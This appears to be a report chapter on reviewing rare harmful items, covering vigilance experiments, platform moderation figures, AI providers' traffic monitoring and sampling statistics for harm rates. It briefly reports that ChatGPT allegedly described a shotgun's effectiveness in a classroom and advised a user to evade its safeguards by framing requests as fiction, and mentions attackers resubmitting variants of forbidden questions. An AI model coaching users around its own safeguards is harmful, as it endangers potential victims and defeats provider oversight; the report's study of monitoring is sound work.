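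Becker and colleagues tested whether adding test items with known targets improves detection of the real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 trials, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 test trials that always had a T helped the students find more of the real ones, with almost no increase in false alarms. Spreading the test trials out worked about as well as putting extra trials in a single block.

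In the second experiment, the students searched for both T and O, and how much they improved on each letter depended on how often it appeared in the test trials. Eye tracking showed that the tests drew their eyes towards shapes like the ones they were tested on. A reviewer whose test messages are all about missing insulin may therefore get better at noticing medicines, but not at noticing a customer who says her ex-husband used the tracking page to find her new address.

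*What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, a guide from the British security research centre CREST, adds that test images may not yet look real enough to make screeners think threats are more common. Convincing customer messages are easier to invent, especially if staff base them on old complaints.

At the parcel company, adding 200 test messages about urgent medicine to the 2,000 in the queue would raise the share of urgent ones from 1 to 10 percent. If the reviewers had a d′ of 3, treated misses and false alarms as equally bad, and set their criterion for the new share, each would catch 78 percent of the urgent messages she received instead of 49 percent. Together they would catch about 16 of the 20 real ones instead of ten, and would read a tenth more messages. This estimate assumes that the tests work by changing the criterion, but Becker and colleagues found no such change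 in their eye-tracking data.

Having a second person read every message would raise the total to about 15 if the two readers' mistakes were unrelated, but the company would have to pay for twice as much reading. Their mistakes would probably be related, since both readers expect urgent messages to be rare and some messages are hard for anyone to recognise. The experiments had mixed results on whether using two searchers reduces the low-prevalence effect. Inserting test items isn't clearly better than adding a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

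Rewards help somewhat. According to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets carried different rewards, but a target's prevalence still influenced them more than its reward. Experimenters have also reduced the low-prevalence effect by falsely telling people they had missed targets. An employer who did this would be lying to its reviewers, who would probably stop believing its feedback once they found out.

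Changing the question can have a larger effect. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people had to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, even when no target was present. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect in three experiments with about 40 adults each, but every display without a target produced a false alarm. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, people again missed rare targets disproportionately.

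The parcel company could try a version of this, although the experiments used pictures rather than messages. The reviewers would read the 2,000 held-back messages in groups of ten and pick the one in each group that most needed a phone call. Staff would then call all 200 of those customers without first checking whether each case was urgent. If the 20 urgent messages were spread at random, about 19 groups would contain at least one, so even perfect picking would miss about one urgent customer.

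## What does the moderation of social platforms show about review at this scale?

Social media companies have for years run the kind of review queue that the parcel company would need, but for billions of items. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items on Facebook and Instagram in three months. About 40,000 people work on safety and security for Meta, which owns both platforms. If all of them did nothing but read for six hours each working day, at 30 seconds an item, they would get through less than 1 percent of 200 billion items in that time. Software therefore has to choose which items people review.

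### From upload to appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to report regularly on how they moderate content. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) explains the process in some detail.

Suppose a man posts an offer of concert tickets that don't exist. Software checks the post in three ways. Rate limits restrict how fast an account can post, which mainly stops bots. Matching tools compare the post with text, links and pictures that Meta has already found to break its rules, and usually remove exact or near copies. AI classifiers estimate how likely new content is to break a rule. They may then leave the post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a human reviewer.

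Posts that users report can also go to reviewers. Software ranks the queue by how severe the suspected violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Reviewers may therefore see a post about suicide before the ticket offer, even if the offer more clearly breaks the rules.

The reviewer decides what happens to the post and records which rule it broke, and Meta uses these labels to train its classifiers. The man can appeal if Meta removes his offer, and a user who reported it can appeal if Meta leaves it up. After that, either may be able to go to a court, an independent dispute body or the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions.

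Meta also checks the system itself. Before it launches a new tool, it runs the tool without letting it act, logs what it would have done, and has reviewers assess the results. Later it audits random samples of decisions by both software and staff. It takes a separate random sample of what users viewed to estimate how much harmful content they saw because nobody caught it in time.

### What Facebook and TikTok report

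In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million pieces of content from Facebook in the EU, excluding advertisements and Marketplace listings, and 81 percent of these removals were automatic. Nearly half of the removals were for spam, and software made 99 percent of those. Software made only 15 percent of the removals for bullying and 11 percent of those for violence and incitement, where decisions depend more on context.

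Users appealed about 2.25 million removals, and Meta restored 786,000 items after appeals, or 35 for every 100 appeals. The error rate for all removals may differ, because people are more likely to appeal when they think the company is wrong. Across all platforms in the EU, users contested 165 million decisions in two years and won about 30 percent of the time, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026).

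Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review. TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the region. People reviewed the other 6.1 million or so removals. If each moderator worked five days a week, that is about 13 removals a day each, or 216 if the automatic ones are included.

Thirteen removals a day are only part of a moderator's work. Moderators also review posts that they leave up, and they may handle appeals and check the software. If they remove one in ten of the items they review, each reviews about 130 a day. The same calculation isn't possible for Facebook, because it shares its reviewers with Instagram and some of them also cover countries outside the EU.

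### Does software find most of the violations?

The share of removals made by software doesn't show how much violating content a platform misses. Suppose users upload 1,000 posts that break the rules. Software removes 94, moderators remove six after users report them, and 900 stay up. Software made 94 percent of the removals, but the platform found only a tenth of the violations. If moderators had ignored three of the six reports, software's share would have risen to 97 percent.

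Meta says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it removed 92 percent of 159 million scam ads before anyone reported them. That percentage has the same limitation, because the 159 million include only the ads Meta caught.

Two other measures, precision and recall, are more useful. Precision is the share of items the software acts on that break a rule, and recall is the share of all rule-breaking items that it finds. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025, the first period under a common EU format. The table shows the figures for four of these platforms, along with accuracy, the share of all items that the software classifies correctly.

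| Platform in the EU | Actions on its own initiative under its terms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| YouTube, without ads | 30.0 million | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100 percent even though its software misses almost half of the violations. The accuracy is this high because nearly everything on the platform is harmless, and leaving harmless posts alone counts as a correct decision.

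TikTok's figures probably describe different content from Facebook's, which makes its seemingly much better results hard to compare. If TikTok's accuracy, precision and recall all come from one set of items, about 96 percent of that set must have broken the rules. Ordinary TikTok videos can't break the rules that often, so the company presumably tested its software on videos that were already under suspicion. If so, its recall is a poor guide to how well the software finds violating videos that nobody suspected. By the same calculation, less than 1 percent of Facebook's set broke the rules, which is closer to what a random selection would contain.

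Snapchat's three figures can't all come from the same set. YouTube's recall would mean that its software finds 15 of every 10,000 violations, a rate so low that it may reflect an unusual way of counting.

The counts are doubtful too. Platforms must also send a record of each decision to a public EU database, which should match their own reports. Trujillo and colleagues found about 170,000 of YouTube's 30 million actions in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

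### Sampling what people saw

Meta's prevalence measure avoids depending on what its software caught. Staff take a random sample of views, meaning occasions when a post appeared on somebody's screen, and label whether each one showed content that breaks the rules. If 20 of 10,000 sampled views did, the estimated prevalence is 0.2 percent. The sample can include posts that no classifier flagged and no user reported. (A later section explains how precise such an estimate can be.)

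Counting views instead of posts gives more weight to content that many people saw. A brutal video with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single view. But the measure doesn't distinguish between a mildly rude picture and footage of a murder if both break the same rule.

According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content made up 0.20 to 0.21 percent of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, or about two million views in every billion. The share was 0.15 to 0.16 percent two quarters earlier, and Meta attributes the rise to world events.

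The result also depends on the people who label the sample. At the end of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from between 0.06 and 0.07 percent to between 0.09 and 0.11 percent. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked, so its earlier figures may have been too low by about a third. Almost all the posts in a random sample are harmless, and people in search experiments missed the most targets when targets were rare.

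Meta announced in March 2026 that it would also use AI to help measure prevalence. In its next report, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook was 0.07 to 0.08 percent, down from 0.10 to 0.11 percent. Meta credited the drop to large language models that found more of this content. That may be right, but if similar models both remove the content and label the sample, they could miss the same posts, and measured prevalence would fall further than real prevalence.

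### Fewer removals and fewer moderators

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would focus automatic enforcement on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for somebody to report the post before acting. It made the change mainly because its software removed too many harmless posts.

Meta had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent by mid-2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The figure covers only over-enforcement, so it leaves out harmful posts that stayed up. The number of mistakes can also fall without any improvement in judgement if a company removes fewer posts. A company that goes from 100 removals, 12 of them wrong, to 25 removals, three of them wrong, makes 75 percent fewer mistakes with the same error rate.

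Meta later reported that more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025, so about one in ten was wrong. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives Meta's counts of wrong removals as more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total. By mid-2026, around 91 percent of removals on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram were correct.

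It is harder to tell whether the change led people to see more harmful content. In the same quarter of 2025, Meta measured more nudity and violent content on both platforms, and more bullying on Facebook. It attributed the increases largely to changes in reviewer training and review procedures. An outsider can't check that explanation without having the old and new reviewers label the same sample.

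Meta also plans to rely less on human reviewers over the next few years by moving to newer AI models and keeping human expertise for the most sensitive and difficult cases. In one test, the new models were better than its existing software and reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities. The test covered only one narrow task, and Meta, which chose it, stands to save on salaries if it needs fewer reviewers.

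The number of TikTok moderators for the EU fell by 41 percent, from 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*) to 3,738 in 2026. The drop doesn't prove that software took over their work, since the company could also have reviewed less or moved some of the work elsewhere.

### Judging the system or the single decision

Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that companies make many of the important moderation choices before they judge individual posts, when they write rules, set the point at which a classifier removes a post, rank the review queue and decide how many people to hire. She thinks people wrongly picture moderation as a long series of court rulings on individual posts. Correcting single decisions leaves the earlier choices in place, and appeals come only from people who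 complain. She wants regulators to examine how companies design and run the whole system, for example by requiring them to publish their plans and report on how well those plans work.

Meta's figures by language support her argument. Meta later restored 5.9 percent of the Slovenian content that its software had acted on, 18.5 percent of the German and 23.1 percent of the Italian. An Italian user who wins an appeal learns that Meta was wrong about one post, but not that Meta reverses automatic decisions in Italian about four times as often as in Slovenian. That difference may arise simply because Italian users appeal more. At the end of 2025, a software bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrong removals, and Meta could fix the problem only by repairing the software.

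The objection to judging moderation by averages is that each wrong decision still affects someone. Meta restored more than 860,000 Facebook accounts in the EU after appeals in the first half of 2025. A shopkeeper who wrongly loses the page where her customers find her isn't helped by the fact that nine in ten removals are correct. A company judged only on averages could also decide that her case isn't worth a reviewer's time.

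Existing remedies don't reach everyone who needs them. If a tenth of Facebook's 23.8 million removals were wrong, that would be 2.4 million mistakes, about three times the number of items Meta restored after appeals. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta wasn't letting users challenge its decisions effectively (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

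Independent reviewers depend on platforms to supply material and carry out decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes under the DSA, received more than 14,000 disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms sent it enough material to review fewer than 150 fully, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. It decided more than 7,300 in the user's favour by default because the platform sent nothing within 30 days. Meta carried out the decisions of such bodies in only 32 percent of Facebook disputes in the first half of 2025.

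Douek's approach still has merit, since a company that fails to answer thousands of disputes has a faulty system. But the shopkeeper also needs her page back, and an audit won't restore it.

### Would this work for AI outputs?

Much of the moderation system depends on posts being public, because strangers see them and report some that software missed. The recipient of a private message can report it too. In six months, Facebook received about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content from EU users, and roughly one in five led to a removal or restriction.

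A chatbot's answer usually goes to the person who asked for it, and he won't report a harmful answer that he wanted. The furniture shop's labels go to a database, so no recipient can report them. The parcel company's replies are more like posts, because they reach customers who may complain.

Ranking by reach doesn't transfer to AI outputs either. Suppose 1,000 harmful posts get a million views between them, and ten of the posts account for 900,000. Moderators who remove those ten early enough can prevent up to 90 percent of the views. If 1,000 harmful AI outputs reach one person each, stopping ten of them prevents 1 percent of the views. A provider can still rank its queue by severity, so that reviewers see help with a weapon before an insult.

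Timing is another difference. Meta took a median of 9.2 hours to act on a notice of illegal content, and acting that late is still worthwhile because it keeps more people from seeing the post. Nine hours after a chatbot answers, the person who asked has probably read the answer and may have acted on it. Review at that point can only help prevent further harm, for example by leading the provider to close an account or correct the model.

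The internal checks transfer much better. A provider can run a new filter without letting it block anything, have people check what it would have blocked, and audit random samples of its decisions. Rate limits work on accounts that send requests just as they do on accounts that post. Appeals can work when a person knows the service refused her request, but a company whose nightly job gets 300 refusals may not notice them.

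Providers could also estimate prevalence by sampling outputs instead of views. They would have to read text that people never meant to publish, such as questions about an illness or a marriage. Harm is often visible in a post itself, but the harm in an AI output can depend on who receives it or what a customer's software does with it, so the labels would be less certain.

Outsiders would have little to compare the results with. On social platforms, researchers can look at public posts, although the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok weren't giving them adequate access. Trujillo and colleagues also used the EU database to find that the platforms' figures didn't match. Private AI outputs leave no such public record, so the public would have to rely on the provider's account of what the filters missed, unless the provider let independent reviewers draw and label the sample.

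## How much of their own traffic do AI companies look at?

AI companies run automatic filters over most of their traffic, but they don't publish how much of it their staff read. They do explain in their help pages and contract terms how long they store requests, what can bring a request to an employee's attention, and which customers can opt out.

### From request to reviewer

Suppose the parcel company sends its 600,000 nightly calls to OpenAI's API on ordinary terms. Under its published data policy for developers, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and for longer if the law requires it or someone might otherwise be harmed. The logs can include the customer's message, the model's reply and the results of automatic classifiers. For ChatGPT, OpenAI says it combines human review with classifiers that check text, images and sound in real time.

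Anthropic also normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, but keeps some longer to enforce its rules. When people delete a conversation in its chat application, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days. If its systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, the company may keep the text for two years and the classifier's scores for seven, as Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains.

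Anthropic gives the most detail about human readers in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy for certain business customers of its strongest models. By default, no employee can read these customers' stored conversations. A flag from an automatic system can give a small group of approved reviewers access, and a log they can't alter records each time they use that access. Anthropic could therefore count how many of these conversations its staff open, but its help pages don't give the number.

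These filters mostly look for customers misusing the model, not for the model's mistakes. The tracking link sent to the woman waiting for insulin broke no rule. A provider could scan all 54 million of the parcel company's calls without an employee seeing any of the three about her parcel. If a manager at the company asked the provider for help a few weeks after hearing about the problem, the provider would probably have deleted the earliest replies.

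### Customers who can opt out

Some business customers can arrange for the provider to store none of their text, which is called zero data retention. OpenAI approves each of these customers individually. It also offers modified abuse monitoring, which keeps the text out of the abuse logs but lets other features store it. With either arrangement, the customer is responsible for ensuring its users follow OpenAI's rules.

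The exemptions have limits. OpenAI keeps any image that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and a person examines it. It can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for a particular model to investigate a severe risk, and its staff may then read what the classifiers flag. Batch processing isn't eligible for zero retention, so OpenAI would store the 50,000 product descriptions that somebody uploads for translation. Anthropic makes exceptions for legal duties and misuse, according to its *API and data retention*, and keeps classifier results even when it doesn't keep the text.

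In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its strongest models, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through. A filter that checks each version separately and keeps no record of it can't detect the series.

Many banks, hospitals and law firms objected that they couldn't let another company store their clients' data. Anthropic discussed the problem with more than 100 business customers and dropped its data retention requirement in September (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Its new system will keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer will decide who reviews flagged activity. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use some of these models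 with zero retention, although real-time classifiers still check all traffic, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

OpenAI had announced a similar system, called Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automatic systems look for patterns across a customer's stored requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Even after a flag, OpenAI's staff can't see the text unless the customer shares it. An employee who suspends an account on this basis does so without having read or judged the requests. The customer gets the full alert, which is useful if a thief is using a stolen password, but a customer that is itself breaking the rules has little reason to share the evidence.

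Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, also combined automatic checks with human review in 2025. It emailed customers once it had confirmed enough abuse, and usually gave them a chance to explain or fix the problem. Customers with highly sensitive data could apply for monitoring without storage or human review.

The table compares ordinary API terms. The Google and Microsoft columns describe their terms in 2025, which may have changed.

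| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal storage for abuse checks | up to 30 days | up to 30 days | 55 days | up to 30 days |
| What can bring in a human reader | a classifier's flag | a classifier's flag | repeated suspicious activity by a customer | signs of abuse found by automatic checks |
| Who can avoid storage | approved customers, with exceptions | approved customers, with exceptions | some cloud customers | approved customers |
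| Share of requests flagged | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Share of outputs staff read | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |

### Does reading a summary count as review?

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool that lets its staff see what people use Claude for without opening individual chats. A model extracts a few facts about each conversation, such as its topic and language. Clio uses these facts to group similar conversations, and a model writes a title and a short description for each group, leaving out private details. Clio then discards groups that come from too few people and sorts the rest into broader categories. An analyst might see a group titled "advice on tenancy disputes" and its share of conversations.

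Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics it already knew, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. The tool helped the company find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write search engine spam. It also showed that other filters had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their own CVs and had missed some harmful translation requests.

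Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Commercial Customers* listed a help page on how Clio analyses usage while protecting users' data. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT messages similarly used models to sort conversations that the researchers never read.

An analyst who reads such a summary hasn't reviewed the outputs behind it. Clio might describe the parcel company's traffic as "customers asking about late deliveries", which would be accurate but wouldn't mention the insulin. Even if Clio grouped the 20 urgent messages separately, it might discard the group as too small. A provider that counted summaries as review could claim 100 percent coverage on a day when nobody opened a conversation.

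Summaries can still help with oversight of the whole system. An analyst could learn from one that thousands of landlords use the model to rank applicants, which no individual landlord would know. The summary wouldn't show whether the rankings are biased, so she would have to ask for a comparison by ethnic group. If she can get the model changed, she is doing the work that Gaube and colleagues assign to developers who watch a system over many tasks. But she depends on a model to group the conversations sensibly, and someone needs to check some of its groupings against the original conversations.

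### What monitoring has found

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. With 1.2 billion users, the same rate would give 1.8 million. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the true number could be quite different.

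OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that would be 1.25 million messages. Reading each one for 30 seconds would take about 1,300 people working eight-hour days. A large company could hire that many people, but 30 seconds isn't long enough to help someone in distress, and reviewers would also need to know what to do next. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it didn't refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The help most of these people get therefore depends on how the model answers and which helplines it suggests.

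In the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue comes from customers who break its terms, according to Mint. These customers probably include other AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. If the percentage was the same throughout the first nine months of the year, they accounted for $1.7 to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion Anthropic took in.

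This doesn't mean that 5 to 7 percent of requests were harmful, because customers pay by the token and a few heavy users can account for a lot of revenue. Some of those users' requests may also have been legitimate. A rival company might send an ordinary maths problem, and a reviewer could read the whole exchange and find nothing wrong, because the violation is in what the company does with the answer. To find it, Anthropic has to look at patterns across accounts, and by then it has usually answered the requests and charged for them.

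### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, first reported what had happened inside OpenAI. In June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automatic system flagged the posts and passed them to staff, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the authorities, according to The Standard. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

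OpenAI confirmed to reporters that it had found the account through its abuse detection efforts and had considered referring it to the police, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. A spokesperson said a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", which the company didn't think the posts showed. It kept this threshold high because it believed alerting the police more often could cause unintended harm.

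The filter worked, and several people paid attention to what it found. They had the power to act and far more time than Cigna's doctors, and they used some of that power by closing the account. But closing an account only stops a person from sending requests through it. The decision about the police mattered most, and employees who had read the same posts disagreed about it.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the killings. Police had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. A referral might have led them to look for guns, or to make another visit with no result. It is also hard to judge OpenAI's threshold without knowing how many similar conversations its staff had read from people who never hurt anyone.

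Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI announced that it had changed its rules and would have told the police about the shooter's messages under the new ones, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that the company later agreed to work more closely with Canadian police and health agencies.

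In September, *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The magazine didn't describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). If *Mother Jones* is right, the model's answers needed correcting as well as the user's behaviour, and banning one user doesn't correct the answers that others get.

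Outsiders still can't check much of this. In September, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about its policies and its chatbot's exchanges with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Several victims and their families are suing the company, which may make more of the record public.

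### The privacy objection

After the shooting, Canadian ministers met OpenAI's leaders to discuss the company's safety measures. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, then wrote in a public statement that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened to introduce a law unless OpenAI changed its approach. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warned that a low mandatory threshold for reporting chats to the police could damage people's privacy. He told BetaKit that people wouldn't want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees no significant difference between that and a chatbot. The sociologist Mike Zajko adds that AI companies already hold a lot of sensitive information and have wide discretion over how they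 use it.

This objection matters because people tell chatbots things they might not tell anyone they know. Someone who expects a stranger to read her messages may stop asking about an illness or a violent husband. Many of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate might have kept quiet if they thought an employee would read their messages or the police might come to their door. Novelists and frightened teenagers also write about violence, and a mistaken report could do them serious harm.

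Geist's comparison with email is imperfect, though, because an email service carries what people write to each other, while an AI company's model writes half of the conversation. The company therefore has more responsibility for what the conversation contains, which is a good reason for its staff to check the model's answers but a weaker reason to send users' words to the police.

A company could have people read more of its traffic without reporting more of it. They could read a limited sample with names removed, solely to find out what the company's model and filters get wrong. (The next section covers how much such a sample can show.) But removing names doesn't always hide who is speaking, and any text a company stores can leak or end up in court.

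People also need to know that someone may read what they type. Canadian privacy regulators found in 2026 that OpenAI had broken privacy laws when it trained its early models, and the company agreed to tell signed-out users that their chats may be reviewed, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. Anthropic goes further by giving some business customers a log of access to their data. A similar log for everyone else would show them whether a stranger had opened their chats.

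## How much can reading a small sample show?

If an AI company let its staff read a few thousand randomly sampled outputs with the names removed, the staff could estimate fairly precisely how often the model makes a common mistake. They would learn very little about a harm that occurs once in a million outputs, however carefully they read.

### The rule of three

Suppose staff read n outputs, chosen at random, and all of them are harmless. If the true share of harmful outputs is p, the chance of drawing n harmless ones in a row is:

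(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This chance falls to 5 percent when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is just under 3. If the harm rate were 3/n or higher, a clean sample would therefore turn up at most one time in twenty. After a clean sample, statisticians say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n, a result they call the rule of three.

The last column of the table applies the rule to the invented provider, which handles one billion requests a day.

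| Outputs read, all harmless | Harm rate is below | Reading time at 30 seconds each | Harmful outputs a day that this still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | 2.5 hours | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 25 hours | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 250 hours | 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million | 25,000 hours | 1,000 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the service, so 3,000 clean outputs give the same upper limit on the harm rate for a small service as for a huge one. But the same rate means far more harmful outputs on the huge one.

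The provider's fifty reviewers together read 10,000 outputs a day, so three million would take them 300 days. They would have a good chance of finding no harmful outputs only if the true rate were well below one in a million. At one in a million, three million outputs contain three harmful ones on average, and even at half that rate the chance of finding none is only 22 percent. If the sample contains one harmful output, the reviewers need to read about 4.7 million outputs in total to support the same limit.

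All of this assumes that readers miss nothing. If they recognise only half of the harmful outputs they read, the limit doubles to 6/n. People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

At the parcel company, the engineer's colleague reads 50 outputs a week. If her first 650 were all fine, she could say that fewer than one in 217 is wrong. But only one message in 10,000 is about urgently needed medicine. Even if she only reads outputs that show how the job sorts messages, she will come across one of these every 200 weeks on average, and about 28,000 customers will have written one in that time.

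### Reading what a filter flags

The provider's reviewers, reading at random, find one seriously harmful output every 100 days on average. Their chance of finding one is about 1 percent a day, so they have a 37 percent chance of finding none in the first 100 days and a 5 percent chance of finding none in 300.

Suppose the provider adds an automatic filter that flags 80 percent of harmful outputs and 0.1 percent of harmless ones for review. Each day it flags 800 of the 1,000 harmful outputs and about a million harmless ones. If the reviewers read 10,000 outputs picked at random from this queue each day, they will find about eight harmful ones a day instead of one every 100 days.

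Reviewers who read outputs flagged by the filter find about 800 times as many harmful ones as they would in a random sample of the same size. The filter catches 80 percent of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. When harm is rare, the gain is roughly the first rate divided by the second, or 0.8/0.001. But only 0.08 percent of the flagged outputs are harmful, and the reviewers see eight of the day's 1,000 harmful outputs. Reading everything the filter flags would take about 5,000 reviewers.

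| Harmful outputs the filter catches | Harmless outputs it wrongly flags | Size of the daily queue | Share of the queue that is harmful | Harmful outputs in 10,000 reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | no filter | 1 billion | 0.0001 percent | 0.01 |
| 80 percent | 0.1 percent | about 1 million | 0.08 percent | 8 |
| 99 percent | 0.1 percent | about 1 million | 0.1 percent | 10 |
| 80 percent | 0.01 percent | 100,800 | 0.8 percent | 79 |
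| 80 percent | 0.001 percent | 10,800 | 7.4 percent | 741 |

These reviewers can't read most of what the filter already flags, so they benefit greatly from fewer false flags but barely at all from a filter that catches nearly everything. A provider can get some of the same benefit by having staff start with the outputs the filter scores as most suspicious.

Weaker signals help much less. OpenAI uses AI models to look for past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and finds that these are about twice as likely as others to contain a problem. Doubling the chance of finding a problem is useful when it affects one conversation in a hundred, but would only cut the provider's wait from 100 days to 50.

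### What does the filter miss?

Reviewers who read only the queue can't see the 200 harmful outputs a day that the filter misses. To estimate that number, someone has to sample the outputs that the filter didn't flag.

Lawyers call this check an elusion test. In an American lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones, and it usually relies on search terms or software to find them. According to the law firm Sidley, the side that made the search tests it by reviewing a random sample of the "null set", the documents that no search term matched and those that its reviewers judged irrelevant.

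In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent dispute over a fan worn around the neck, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two that it should have handed over, according to the decision on FindLaw. At that rate, the null set would contain about 490 such documents. But because the sample turned up only two, the 95 percent range runs from about 60 to 1,800.

Elusion testing has become popular partly because other checks are burdensome when relevant documents are rare. According to *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, an article from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, it is then hard to randomly sample enough documents to estimate how much of the relevant material a search found. But an elusion test also requires a lot of reading when misses are very rare, and AI providers have this problem in an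 extreme form. One in every five million outputs that the invented provider's filter leaves unflagged is a miss. Fifty reviewers who read only unflagged outputs would find one miss every 500 days. To show that there are no more than 200 misses a day, they would have to read 15 million outputs without finding one, which would take 125,000 hours.

The parcel company handles far fewer messages, but a test there can still mislead. Its filter flags 2,000 of the 200,000 daily messages. If staff read 3,000 of the others and find nothing urgent, they can say that fewer than 0.1 percent of the unflagged messages are urgent, which allows up to 198 a day. Only 20 urgent messages arrive each day, so the filter could be missing all of them. To show that it misses fewer than two a day, staff would have to read 297,000 unflagged messages without finding an urgent one, which would take nearly 2,500 hours.

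ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion test, which samples only the null set, can make a search look more complete than it was. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified. A provider whose filter flagged a million outputs and missed 200 harmful ones could claim to catch 99.98 percent of harmful outputs if it counted every flagged output as harmful. If only 800 of the flagged outputs were harmful, the true figure would be 80 percent.

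### Sampling suspicious items more heavily

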